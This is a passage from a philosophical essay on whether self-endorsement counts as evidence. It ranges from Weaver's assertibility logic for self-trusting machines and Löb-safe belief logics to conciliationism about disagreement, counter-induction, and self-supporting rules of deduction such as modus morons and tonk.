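One can also keep proofs and change the logic. Weaver's solution to the four paradoxes uses a predicate for what is *assertible*, meaning there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. If A is true, one may infer that A is assertible. But no general rule allows the reverse inference, because such a rule would imply that every justification is correct, including those that rely on the rule. Weaver also drops the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not.

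Without these two principles, the usual paradox does not produce a contradiction. Let L be a sentence that is true exactly if L is not assertible. If we assume L, it follows both that L is assertible and that it isn't, so L is false. To get a contradiction, we would also have to show that L is not assertible, which the system cannot infer from the falsity of L.

Weaver starts from a system S that contains PA and adds the new predicate, its rules and an axiom saying that all the main axioms are assertible. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, by showing that each step of a proof preserves assertibility. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. If a machine may act on A, Weaver lets it act on "A is assertible" too. When an assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can therefore infer that A is assertible and act without checking the proof. The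 same rule handles the other three paradoxes. For example, if every instance of a general statement is provable, then every instance is assertible, and the system can infer that the general statement is assertible.

Delegation is still difficult, because the machine has to approve in advance whatever its successor will do. Weaver's solution gives each agent in an endless line a number that is one less than the previous agent's. Ordinary natural numbers can't decrease forever, so these numbers have to be non-standard. Weaver doubts that the problem has a standard solution.

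The system's endorsement of itself is no evidence that it is sound, because the proof goes through for any S. If S is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. But if S is PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged system proves both that its own consistency is assertible and that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver's rules also allow an interpretation on which every sentence is assertible. The machine is therefore justified in acting only to the extent that there are independent reasons to believe S is sound.

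### Logics of belief without introspection

Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics of knowledge and belief instead leave out the introspection step, which Löb's argument needs, and add a weaker condition on belief.

| Principle | Most standard logics | Löb-safe logics |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever someone knows is true | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody believes both a statement and its negation | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who knows or believes something also knows or believes that they do | Yes | No |
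| Someone who doesn't know or believe something knows or believes that they don't | Yes | No |
| Someone believes a statement only if they could, for all they believe, know it | No | Yes, in the stronger version |

The less demanding version replaces the last condition with a weaker one, under which someone believes a statement only if some of their evidence supports the claim that they know it. Ahrenbach rejects the more demanding rule that anyone who believes a statement also believes that they know it. He considers that rule overconfident, and it would bring introspection back, since anyone who believes that they know something would also believe that they believe it.

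These logics block Löb's theorem, but they are still vulnerable to paradoxes of self-reference. The argument showing that even Willard's systems can't prove their own soundness also works for knowledge, using a sentence that is true exactly if a certain person doesn't know it. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this version, the *knower paradox*, in 1960. It needs only the principles that whatever is known is true and that people know what the logic proves, and Ahrenbach keeps both. He could avoid the paradox by excluding such sentences, but he criticises the standard logics for relying on that exclusion.

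Even if the logics were consistent, satisfying their condition on belief wouldn't show that a person's beliefs are correct. Someone who believes the earth is flat can satisfy the stronger version if they think they might know it is.

### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

Mathematicians often make good guesses without a proof. For example, about one in ln *N* of the numbers up to *N* is prime, so if we treat "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent, we should expect about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of primes that differ by two. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The guess has to remain open to revision as new arguments are added. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for primes that differ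 by one, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

A heuristic estimator could trust itself in roughly the way a logical inductor does. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One of their conditions is that its current estimate should equal its estimate of the value it would give after seeing more arguments. Individual arguments can still make an estimate worse, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect even of a good estimator.

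Nobody has yet found an estimator that meets all the requirements in the 2022 paper, and the 2024 paper describes further barriers to building an accurate one. An estimator that ignored every argument would satisfy the condition about future estimates, just as the stubborn reasoner trusts its future beliefs, but it would fail the requirement that proofs be able to change its estimates. Here too, self-trust is informative only in a method that also responds to evidence.

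Recent work on self-improving AI has mostly not tried to restore full self-trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection as a partial solution to the Löbian obstacle, and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) contrasts research on the obstacle with Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is worthwhile.

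*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI system can't be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as people all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Suppose, for example, that a program runs the system on the question of whether the program will output 1, and then does the opposite of what the system says. Someone who trusts the system can infer that it will decline to answer, and can then work out what the program does in that case. The system can't give the same answer without making it false. But the person's answer is only as reliable as their assumption that the system is accurate, which the argument gives no reason to believe.

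## Views about disagreement that tell their holders to doubt them

In *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, Fleisher borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which two friends split a restaurant bill. One calculates that they each owe $43, and the other gets $45. Neither has reason to think the other is worse at arithmetic. Many philosophers think both friends should become less confident in their answers.

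*Conciliationism* applies the same idea to disagreements in general. An *epistemic peer* is someone with the same evidence who is equally good at assessing it. According to conciliationism, a person who learns that a peer disagrees should move their credence significantly towards the peer's. The best-known version, the *equal weight view*, says to give a peer's conclusion as much weight as one's own. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that if this view were false, people could get evidence that they were better judges than their peers just by noticing that the peers disagreed, which he considers absurd. On the opposing *steadfast* view, people should keep their original credence.

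Philosophers disagree about conciliationism too. Weatherson observes that some of his equally talented and informed friends believe the equal weight view and some don't. Conciliationists who recognize such disagreement therefore seem to have to lose confidence in their own view. Many critics consider this objection decisive, and Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, describes it as the charge that the view defeats itself by its own reasoning.

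### Two disagreements with the same person

Christensen illustrates the problem with a philosopher called Alma (some of the figures are added). Her credence in physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is 0.9. She meets Bento, a peer whose credence is 0.1, and splits the difference, so her credence falls to 0.5. Bento then mentions that he also rejects conciliationism in favour of the steadfast view. If their credences in conciliationism are again 0.9 and 0.1, Alma's falls to 0.5 there too.

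Next, another peer disagrees with her about free will, and their credences are once more 0.9 and 0.1. Conciliationism tells Alma to move to 0.5, and the steadfast view tells her to stay at 0.9. She now thinks that these views are equally likely to be right. If she averages their advice, weighting each view by her credence in it, she arrives at 0.7, which neither view recommends. The result depends on what she happens to think about disagreement when the dispute comes up:

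| Credence in conciliationism | Credence it recommends about free will | Weighted average of the two views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

The same difficulty affects her opinion about physicalism. She lowered her credence to 0.5 because of conciliationism, but she now gives a probability of 0.5 to a view on which she should have stayed at 0.9. Her own estimate of the rational credence is therefore 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. So conciliationism seems to require a credence of 0.5 directly and a higher one indirectly.

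When Alma's credence in conciliationism is 0.5, she doesn't yet rank a rival above it. If she meets two more opponents like Bento and gives all four opinions equal weight, her credence falls to 0.3, and conciliationism becomes self-undermining. Whether conciliationism passes the test therefore depends on how many of her peers accept it.

### Elga's argument for an exemption

Adam Elga returned to the subject in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement*. He first rejects a simpler objection to conciliationism. Suppose a conciliationist expects rain and a stubborn friend doesn't. The conciliationist moves towards the friend's view, but the friend doesn't budge, so they still disagree. If the conciliationist has to move again each time, he will end up agreeing with the friend almost completely. Elga replies that another opinion should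 change someone's mind only to the extent that it is independent of the opinions they have already considered. The conciliationist knew the friend was stubborn, so hearing the same opinion again tells him nothing new.

Elga thinks the objection from disagreement about disagreement succeeds. A person's view of disagreement is part of their inductive method. Suppose method M prescribes one set of beliefs for anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, and method N prescribes an incompatible set. If M also requires anyone who sees lightning to switch to N, then M gives contradictory instructions to someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow. Elga argues that becoming uncertain between two methods can lead to the same conflict, because it also changes how a person responds to later evidence.

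He concludes that nobody can coherently be conciliatory about everything. But he doesn't think this supports the steadfast view, because conciliationists can exempt their own view. They can move toward the other side's opinion about physicalism, free will and the weather, but stay confident in conciliationism.

### Whether the exemption is arbitrary

The exemption looks like a trick to save the theory. If Bento's opinion should affect Alma's confidence in physicalism, it seems that it should also affect her confidence in conciliationism, which is at least as difficult a subject. Elga answers that any fundamental method, not just one for handling disagreement, has to be dogmatic about its own correctness if its advice is to be consistent. He argues that one of Lewis's consumer magazines would have the same reason to rank itself first, since it can't recommend particular toasters and also rate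 a magazine with contrary recommendations as better.

This answer works only if conciliationism is fundamental in Elga's sense, meaning that no other method governs or evaluates its use. But philosophers do evaluate it, using cases such as the restaurant bill and arguments about reliability. Someone who lost confidence in conciliationism for those reasons would be using a more basic method to reject a less basic one, which is not inconsistent.

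Passing the test with the help of this exemption is also no evidence that conciliationism is correct, because a designer could add the same exemption to a bad rule, as with Willard's axiom. For example, someone could trust horoscopes on every subject except the reliability of horoscopes. This is no objection to Elga's argument, because he needs the exemption only to avoid a contradiction.

Other philosophers have tried to avoid the contradiction differently. Fleisher reports John Pittard's argument that staying confident respects the spirit of conciliationism better than giving way does, because Bento advises people not to give way. Fleisher worries that there are several ways to respect that spirit. Matheson (2015), in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*, weakens conciliationism so that disagreement reduces a person's justification for a belief, but other evidence can cancel that effect. The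 disagreement then no longer settles what a person should believe, so it can't produce conflicting final instructions. But the weaker view gives less guidance on what Alma should believe after talking to Bento.

### Thinking that one's own belief is irrational

Christensen and Fleisher both deny that there is a contradiction. Conciliationism requires Alma to have a credence of 0.5 in physicalism and to become less confident in conciliationism, and she can do both. These requirements conflict only if losing confidence in conciliationism means that she should stop following it. That is a further principle, which isn't part of conciliationism. Fleisher formulates it as the requirement to follow the rules of whichever theory one has most credence in.

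In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, Christensen attacks principles of this kind. *Epistemic akrasia* means holding a belief that you think is irrational. Christensen argues that this is usually absurd because irrational beliefs are usually inaccurate, but that it can be reasonable if someone has reason to expect the rational belief and the accurate one to differ.

One of his examples, which Sophie Horowitz adapted from Timothy Williamson, involves a dart that can land only at the points of a fine, invisible grid. Wherever it lands, the thrower can narrow its position down to that point and the four next to it, and should give each a credence of 0.2. Suppose it lands at a point *p*. The thrower should have a credence of 0.8 that it is at one of the four neighbours of *p*. But this credence is rational only if the dart is at *p*. If it were at a neighbour, the rational credence would be 0.2.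 The thrower should therefore be 80% confident that their own credence is irrationally high.

Another example, closer to Alma's situation, involves doubt about what rationality requires. Dara's professors are respected experts who teach that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They agree that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate but don't count them as rational. Dara has good reason to trust them about rationality, so he may become confident that it isn't rational to believe that his sandwich will nourish him. He should still believe that it will, and eat it.

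Christensen applies this to Alma by supposing that Bento rejects conciliationism because he thinks rational people make up their own minds. Alma comes to think he is probably right, and therefore that her low credence in physicalism is probably irrational. But she also thinks Bento is a more reliable philosopher than she is, so she expects the low credence to be more accurate than her original 0.9. This gives her a good reason to keep it that doesn't depend on her being confident in conciliationism.

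This reply relies on Bento having an unusual view of rationality. Many steadfast philosophers would say that sticking to one's own judgement also leads to more accurate beliefs. Christensen therefore considers Eva, who has lowered her credence in physicalism from 0.9 to 0.5 after disagreeing with a peer, Felix. Felix tells her that conciliatory credences are inaccurate in philosophy and that she should use the guide *Philosophically Appropriate Credences*, which puts physicalism at 0.1. If Felix got his opinion from the guide, splitting the difference again and moving to 0.3 would count the same evidence twice. If he formed it independently, the guide is new evidence and Eva should lower her credence further, but she still ends up with only one credence.

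More generally, one could write out conciliationism as a complete list that gives a single response to every possible body of evidence, including evidence that conciliationism is false. Such a list can't require two different credences in the same claim in response to the same evidence. Christensen thinks Elga's claim that a method must be dogmatic is true in the sense that a method can't recommend credences that differ from the ones it recommends. Its users still don't have to be certain that it is correct.

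Christensen seems to be right about this, which reduces the practical difference between him and Elga. Both can tell Alma to split the difference about physicalism and to keep doing so in later disputes. They disagree about whether she should stay confident in the rule. Someone who insists that akrasia is always irrational will side with Elga, but will have to explain what is wrong with Dara's attitude to his sandwich.

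### What the objection would rule out

If a view were wrong whenever it could require people to doubt it, many ordinary views about evidence would be wrong too. In Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Amelia, a pilot, calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then notices that she is flying at 11,000 feet, where lack of oxygen often impairs people's judgement without their feeling it. Her calculation is correct, but Christensen argues that she should become less confident in it. Any principle that requires this could also apply to her belief in the principle itself, since she might have worked it out while short of oxygen.

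One can avoid this by denying that evidence about one's own reliability should ever affect one's other beliefs. But Amelia could then reason that her instruments show enough fuel and that she got this answer, so her judgement must be fine. She would be relying on the calculation she has reason to doubt.

Conciliationism may be false for reasons that don't depend on applying it to itself. *More Hope for Conciliationism* lists objections that the view leads to unwanted scepticism, requires people to ignore evidence and gives bad advice.

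### Defending a view without believing it

Someone who accepts Christensen's reply may still wonder how conciliationists can keep defending conciliationism when their credence in it is below 0.5. Fleisher answers that they can *endorse* it without believing it. Researchers who endorse a theory assert it, defend it and base their research on it, and they don't abandon it at the first serious objection. They don't have to think it is probably true, only that it might be.

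Some reasons to endorse a theory are not reasons to believe it. For example, a theory may be easy to test, or too few people may be working on it. Neither fact makes the theory more likely to be true, but research is likely to go better if someone defends it. A philosopher whose credence in conciliationism has fallen below 0.5 can therefore continue to endorse it.

This seems a good account of how researchers behave, and it answers the charge that conciliationists are hypocrites. But it implies that someone can defend a theory without having evidence for it. If someone endorses conciliationism because it has too few defenders, their endorsement doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe it.

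Fleisher also offers an optional principle that people should follow the theories they endorse when doing research in the relevant field. He warns against relying on a merely endorsed theory in practical matters, where mistakes could do harm. Under this principle, a conciliationist would lower their credence when disagreeing in a seminar on disagreement, but would need some other reason to lower it when disagreeing about a restaurant bill. The restaurant case was one of the main reasons to find conciliationism plausible, so it would be odd if the view applied only in the seminar.

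### True views that nobody should currently believe

Fleisher distinguishes a self-undermining view from a *self-refuting* one. The claim that nobody has any beliefs is self-refuting, because it would be false if anyone believed it. Alma's believing conciliationism doesn't make it false, but because some of her peers reject it, conciliationism implies that she shouldn't be confident in it. If all her peers came to accept it, she could believe it without difficulty. Christensen accepts that it may not currently be rational for anyone to be highly confident in conciliationism, but he points out that the same is true of physicalism and most other contested views in philosophy.

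While philosophers remain divided over conciliationism, it requires its believers to lose confidence in it whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the objection provides little evidence about whether conciliationism is correct. The division itself may be evidence if competent philosophers are more likely to reject a false view than a true one. But their opinions would then count against conciliationism in the same way that they count against physicalism, and a person could take them into account without applying conciliationism to itself.

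The steadfast view also passes the test, but its passing is just as uninformative. Someone who ignores disagreement on every subject will also ignore disagreement about the steadfast view, even if that view is wrong.

### Beliefs that imply they have an unreliable source

Some sets of beliefs undermine themselves because of what they imply about their own origin. Suppose Oscar is more optimistic than his brother Peter, and comes to believe that he inherited a gene for optimism and Peter didn't. If he is right, his optimism comes from the gene and not from anything he knows about the future, so by his own account he has no reason to trust it.

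A psychologist called Beth has a similar problem. She believes that humans are machines that respond to stimuli and learn from rewards, and that such machines can't reason about representations of the world. Her theory implies that she can't have reached it by that kind of reasoning.

Unlike Alma, neither Oscar nor Beth needs to meet an opponent. There is an argument that a set of beliefs like Oscar's or Beth's can never be trustworthy. If the set were trustworthy, whatever it implies would be true, including that it is untrustworthy. This is a contradiction, so the set is untrustworthy.

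The argument is valid if "trustworthy" means that everything the set implies is true. But people normally call a source trustworthy if it is right most of the time. A person could have a hundred beliefs, 95 of them true, and one of the five false ones could be that most of their beliefs are false. Oscar may be an excellent judge of the future who has read a bad article about genetics. So the argument shows that one can't trust the whole set, but not which beliefs to give up. Oscar can remove the conflict by becoming less optimistic or by giving up his belief about the gene.

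If Oscar is nearly certain that a project will succeed and seriously suspects that the gene has misled him about it, he has to change one of those opinions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, a person who knows they have a credence above 0.99 in a claim can't coherently give a probability above 5% to being highly confident in it and wrong. They would be giving the claim's falsehood a probability of less than 1% and more than 5% at once.

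Oscar's optimism may be correct even if it is untrustworthy. If the gene would have made him equally optimistic whatever the future held, his optimism is not evidence either way about the future (its likelihood ratio is 1). He should then believe whatever his other evidence supports, which may be that things will go well. The gene would give him a reason to be pessimistic only if it made people optimistic more often when things were about to go badly.

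Beth's case is less clear, because she can reply that she wrote her book by responding to one stimulus after another. Critics may say that she is defending her theory by redefining terms. But a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings is often right, and we needn't suppose that it reasons about representations. Beth's theory undermines itself only if it also implies that such learning can't reliably lead people to true theories of psychology. If she can explain how it does, her belief in the theory may be justified, though not by reasoning as she used to understand it.

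If Beth can't explain this, her theory could still be true. People might be machines of this kind and have no way of finding out, just as conciliationism might be true even though nobody should be confident in it. But she can no longer claim to have good evidence for the theory. More agreement among psychologists wouldn't help, because her theory would give the same reason to doubt their opinions. Nobody else has a good reason to believe it either, unless someone has evidence that doesn't depend on human reasoning.

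This kind of test is easy to pass, as it was for the fortune-teller. Someone who believes that all their beliefs, including this one, came from divine revelation passes it. Beth would also pass if she had never asked how people come to believe theories.

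## Counter-induction, a bad rule that supports itself

*Induction* is reasoning from cases someone has observed to cases they haven't. A dog does this when it learns to expect food at the sound of a bell. Most people would say they trust induction because it works. Science has a long record of successful predictions, so they expect its methods to go on succeeding.

David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that this defence assumes its own conclusion. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, restates Hume's argument as a dilemma. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, finds that all the black ones so far taste of liquorice, and infers that every black ball in the urn does. A deductive argument can't justify this inference, because a valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and the next black ball might have no taste. An inductive argument, such as "Induction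 has succeeded so far, so it will succeed next time", would use the same kind of inference it is meant to justify.

### Circular premises and circular rules

The philosopher Max Black argued that the defence isn't circular in the usual sense. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion, or something equivalent to it, is among its premises. For about two thousand years, mathematicians offered proofs of Euclid's fifth postulate that relied on an extra assumption equivalent to that postulate. A *rule-circular* argument, by contrast, is an argument that a rule is reliable in which one of the steps uses that rule. Black's example concerns this rule:

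from "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B", infer "the next A will probably be B"

If most past uses of the rule with true premises have led to true conclusions, the rule lets us infer that its next use with true premises will probably lead to a true conclusion too. This argument's premise describes only past uses, so it doesn't contain the conclusion.

Peter Achinstein replied in 1962 that Black's argument is still circular, because nobody is entitled to draw its conclusion unless they already assume that the rule is reliable. This requirement is too strong. Lewis Carroll showed that if every rule had to appear as a premise, we would need another rule to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion, then a premise about that rule, and so on forever. In *Knowledge of Logic* (2001), Boghossian also rejects the requirement that a reasoner must first know that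 their premises support their conclusion. But Achinstein was right that Black's argument can't help anyone who doubts the rule.

Salmon accepts that Black's argument is not premise-circular, but thinks it still begs the question because bad rules can support themselves in the same way.

### One record, two endorsements

*Counter-induction* is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. Someone who has met mostly dark-eyed Italians would predict by induction that the next one will have dark eyes, and by counter-induction that the next one will have light eyes.

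Suppose people have tried both rules on the same 1,000 occasions, each with two possible outcomes. The rules always disagree, so exactly one of them is right each time. We can then use each rule to predict which of the two will be right on the next occasion:

| Successes in 1,000 trials | Induction's prediction | Counter-induction's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Induction 800, counter-induction 200 | Induction will be right | Counter-induction will be right |
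| Induction 200, counter-induction 800 | Counter-induction will be right | Induction will be right |

If induction has been right 800 times, both rules endorse themselves. Counter-induction has usually failed, so by its own standard it is due to succeed. If induction has usually failed instead, each rule recommends the other, and a person who switched would immediately get advice to switch back. So any record that leads one rule to endorse itself leads the other to do the same. Someone who learned that both rules endorsed themselves could infer that induction had the better record, but would still need a reason to prefer the rule with the better record.

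The two endorsements respond differently to later events. Suppose counter-induction has succeeded 200 times out of 1,000 and now, as it predicts, begins to succeed every time. After 601 more successes, its record is 801 out of 1,601. Success is then the usual result, so counter-induction predicts its own failure. It endorses itself only while its record is bad. Induction, with 800 successes out of 1,000, would stop endorsing itself after 601 failures in a row, but no run of successes would make it stop.

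### Whether the difference is a defect

Someone who reasons counter-inductively won't be troubled that their rule supports itself only while it is failing. They think a bad record is a good sign, so for them the support appears exactly when it should. If a critic points out that this support has itself usually been wrong, they will take that as a good sign too. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines beings who think like this. When asked why they keep using assumptions that never seem to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

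Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the rules that will mostly succeed in future have a good past record, as do 5% of the rules that will mostly fail. Induction endorses itself if its record is good, so its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5 = 19 in its favour. Counter-induction endorses itself if its record is bad, so its ratio is 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.05, and its endorsement is strong evidence against it. But these rates assume the past is a guide to the future, and a counter-inductivist would swap them and get the opposite results. The difference in stability therefore separates the two rules only for people who already reason inductively.

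The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* proposes treating a way of forming beliefs as innocent until proven guilty. On this view, rule-circular support is acceptable only if there is no specific reason to doubt the rule, and counter-induction doesn't qualify because it has usually led to false conclusions. This is a fair description of how people judge induction and counter-induction, but past failures are a reason to doubt counter-induction only if we already reason inductively.

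Counter-induction can also lead to inconsistent predictions, whatever its track record. Suppose a third of the balls drawn from an urn have been red, a third white and a third blue. Most have not been red, so someone using counter-induction would conclude that the next ball will probably be red. The same reasoning implies that it will probably be white and that it will probably be blue, but three incompatible outcomes can't each be more likely than not. Someone using induction would conclude that the ball will probably not be red, probably not white and probably not blue, which is consistent with a probability of one third for each.

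This is a good reason to reject the simple rule, but not to reject every way of expecting reversals. In an example from Yudkowsky, the first nine balls drawn from an urn are three red and six white. Someone who thinks the urn's maker picked the proportion of red at random should give a probability of 4/11 that the next ball is red. Someone certain that the urn began with ten balls of each colour should say 7/11, because seven red and four white balls are left. The second person expects the colour that has come up less often, and their credences obey the laws of probability. Similarly, someone who thought that each sunrise used up one of a limited supply would become less confident of the next one every day.

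### Bad rules of deduction

Defenders of deduction don't rely on a track record, but Haack (1976) argued in *The Justification of Deduction* that it faces a dilemma like Hume's. An inductive justification would be too weak, since it could show at most that valid arguments with true premises usually have true conclusions, and a deductive one would be circular. Huber, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017), proposes using induction to justify deduction and deduction to justify induction, each as a means to a different end. Someone who doubted both would still have no trusted method to start from.

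*Modus ponens* is the rule that from A and "if A, then B" we may infer B. Haack compared it with a bad rule that she called *modus morons*, which goes from B and "if A, then B" to A. It would let someone infer that it is snowing because it is cold, and it is always cold when it snows. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Yet one can defend both rules from the truth table for "if", which says that a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false:

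| Step | Defence of modus ponens | Defence of modus morons |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose | A and "if A, then B" are true | B and "if A, then B" are true |
| By the truth table | If A and "if A, then B" are true, then B is true | If A is true, then (if "if A, then B" is true, B is true) |
| By the rule itself | B is true | A is true |

In the defence of modus morons, the part in brackets holds because we have supposed that B is true. Modus morons then lets its user reason backwards from that part to "A is true". Both defences are correct until the last line, where each uses the rule being defended.

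Haack later wrote in *The Grounds of Logic* that she never thought modus morons was a good rule. The difficulty is explaining why its defence is worse than that of modus ponens without taking modus ponens for granted. In *Deviant Rules*, Bloch, Pleitz and colleagues offer an answer based on natural deduction, in which each logical word has its own rules of inference.

The logician Arthur Prior invented an even worse case, the word "tonk". From any statement A, one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer B. So from "snow is white" one can infer "snow is white tonk the moon is cheese", and from that, the moon is cheese. Boghossian sets out an argument for the first of these rules, which he credits to Crispin Wright:

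1. "P tonk Q" is true if and only if "P" is true tonk "Q" is true.
2. Suppose P.
3. Then "P" is true.
4. So "P" is true tonk "Q" is true, by the first tonk rule.
5. So "P tonk Q" is true, from lines 1 and 4.
6. So P tonk Q.
7. Therefore, if P, then P tonk Q.

Line 1 has the same form as the standard explanation of "and", which is that "P and Q" is true if and only if "P" is true and "Q" is true. Line 7 states the rule used in line 4. A similar argument supports the other tonk rule.

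These rules can support themselves because they can support almost any statement. Tonk leads from any statement to any other in two steps. Modus morons does nearly as much, since by the truth table "if A, then B" is true whenever B is, so any true B will yield any A. A user who looked for objections to either rule could therefore also use it to prove that it is unreliable, just as an inconsistent system of arithmetic proves both that it is consistent and that it isn't.

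But other bad rules are harder to detect. Boghossian describes one, due to Marcus Giaquinto, that lets a user infer "all snow is white" from any statement. To defend the rule, the user supposes P, applies the rule to infer that all snow is white, and concludes that if P, then all snow is white. Since P could be any statement, the rule seems always to preserve truth. It adds only one conclusion to ordinary logic, and a user who never saw dirty snow might never run into a contradiction.

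### Knowledge from a rule that happens to be reliable

In 1984 the philosopher James Van Cleve defended the inductive justification of induction by appealing to *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it. The believer doesn't need to know beforehand that the process is reliable. *The Reliabilist Justification of Induction* summarises this kind of argument. People can infer from induction's past success that it is reliable. If it is, their belief is true and a reliable process produced it, so they know that induction is reliable.

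The conclusion depends on induction being reliable. If counter-induction were reliable, someone who used it to conclude that it was reliable would have knowledge too. When the two rules make opposite predictions, at most one can be right most of the time, and the argument doesn't establish which. On Van Cleve's view, people who already use a reliable rule can gain knowledge from its self-support, but people who are unsure of their rule can't use it to find out whether it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* adds that such a view makes knowledge too easy for someone who has no idea whether their source is reliable. And once a person has a reason to think that a source is unreliable, an argument based on that source can't remove the doubt.

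Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, also starts from reliabilism but is stricter about the track record. Suppose someone argues that a thermometer will be accurate because it has been accurate before. If their only evidence of its past accuracy is that they believed its readings, Lipton calls this self-certification and considers it worthless. The argument is a good one if they checked the readings another way. His test is whether the person would have drawn the conclusion if it had been false. A generally unreliable thermometer would probably have failed some of the checks.

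Induction's record passes this test in the same way, because people can see whether the rain they predicted has fallen. Lipton concludes that the record supports induction about as well as ordinary evidence supports other inductive conclusions, though it won't persuade someone who refuses to reason inductively. Counter-induction fails the test, since its users would conclude that it was reliable even if it wasn't. Induction's support for itself is therefore evidence, but the evidence comes from the 800 successes, not from its endorsement of itself. That evidence also depends on assuming that a rule about to fail would already have failed more often, which is what Hume questioned.

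Black had made a more limited claim for self-support. He conceded to Hume's followers that it can't justify induction from nothing, but argued that it can strengthen the case for a rule that people already have some reason to trust. If someone expects a rule to be right about 70% of the time and finds that it has been right 95% of the time, they can reasonably trust it more, even if they use a rule of the same kind to generalise from its record. The check could also have lowered their trust, by showing a rate of 55%. Salmon doesn't dispute that such a check could be useful, but he isn't convinced that Black has shown where the initial trust comes from.

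### Rules that need no prior argument

Boghossian argues that if nobody could ever use a rule in its own defence, then nobody could justify modus ponens or anything people infer with it, including the claim that modus ponens is unjustifiable. He therefore allows rule-circular arguments for rules that give words their meaning. Someone who never inferred B from A and "if A, then B" arguably wouldn't mean "if" by that word. Without a disposition to reason this way, a person couldn't ask whether modus ponens is valid. Boghossian concludes that people may use such a rule without first arguing for it, and can then use it to justify the belief that it is valid.

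This restriction excludes tonk. If A is true and B is false, the first tonk rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no truth table fits both rules and "tonk" has no meaning. The restriction also excludes the rule about snow, because nobody has to accept that rule to understand "all".

The restriction excludes every invalid rule, because Boghossian counts a rule as giving a word its meaning only if the resulting meaning makes the rule preserve truth. So anyone who knows that a rule qualifies can already conclude that it is valid, and learns nothing more from the circular argument. Someone who doesn't know this can't tell from the argument alone whether their rule is like modus ponens or like tonk. Boghossian accepts that his defence won't persuade a sceptic, but he thinks people can be justified without being able to persuade one. If he is right, people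 are entitled to keep using their basic logical rules and to believe that those rules are valid, but the self-support is not evidence for someone still deciding which rules to use.

His defence probably doesn't extend to induction. A counter-inductivist who predicts that the next Italian will have light eyes seems to mean what everyone else means by those words, and to be wrong.

### Examining a method from inside

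Yudkowsky argues that people can examine their minds only with the minds they already have, and that even someone who handed the job to a computer program would be relying on their own decision to trust it. So he uses everything he knows to answer "should I trust induction?", as he would for any difficult question, rather than looking for a class of privileged rules. He notes that induction has usually produced good results, which a universe with simple, stable laws would explain. Natural selection would explain why human brains use induction, since brains that expected the opposite of whatever usually happened would quickly have died out.

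Yudkowsky admits that this reasoning is circular, but he distinguishes it from a sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" and "a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". If believing the sheet were a way to learn the mass of helium, people could discover the laws of physics without observing the world. Someone who trusts induction can explain how their beliefs came to match the world, although they needed induction to reach that explanation, whereas even someone who believed the sheet could not explain how its contents did.

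Examining a method by its own standards can also give reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky's example is people who lose their religious faith. While still believers, and without first adopting a neutral point of view, they notice unanswered prayers, or parts of the story that make no sense even by its own standards. Similarly, if nature stopped being regular, any survivors would have reason to question induction.

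He doesn't treat self-approval as evidence. He says that the aim is to get things right, and that people who keep correcting their methods become more consistent as a side effect. He raises the objection that most minds generated at random would still be wrong after becoming self-consistent, and answers that natural selection did not produce human minds at random. So by his argument, people can keep using induction while they look for faults in it. A search that could have found serious faults and didn't is some evidence for the method, for the same reason that Lipton's checks on a thermometer are.

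The same advice would not help a counter-inductivist. They would examine their method as thoroughly as they could, find that it had nearly always failed, and take that as a reason to trust it. If someone told them that natural selection had eliminated minds like theirs, they would expect to survive. Yudkowsky advises not being born with assumptions of this kind, though he doubts that this will satisfy philosophers.

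## Many incompatible systems that each endorse themselves

Induction and counter-induction both endorse themselves, although they make opposite predictions and induction has the better record. Cases like this suggest a general objection to treating self-endorsement as evidence. If two methods conflict on a question, at most one is correct about it, and if both endorse themselves, the endorsements don't show which, if either, is correct.

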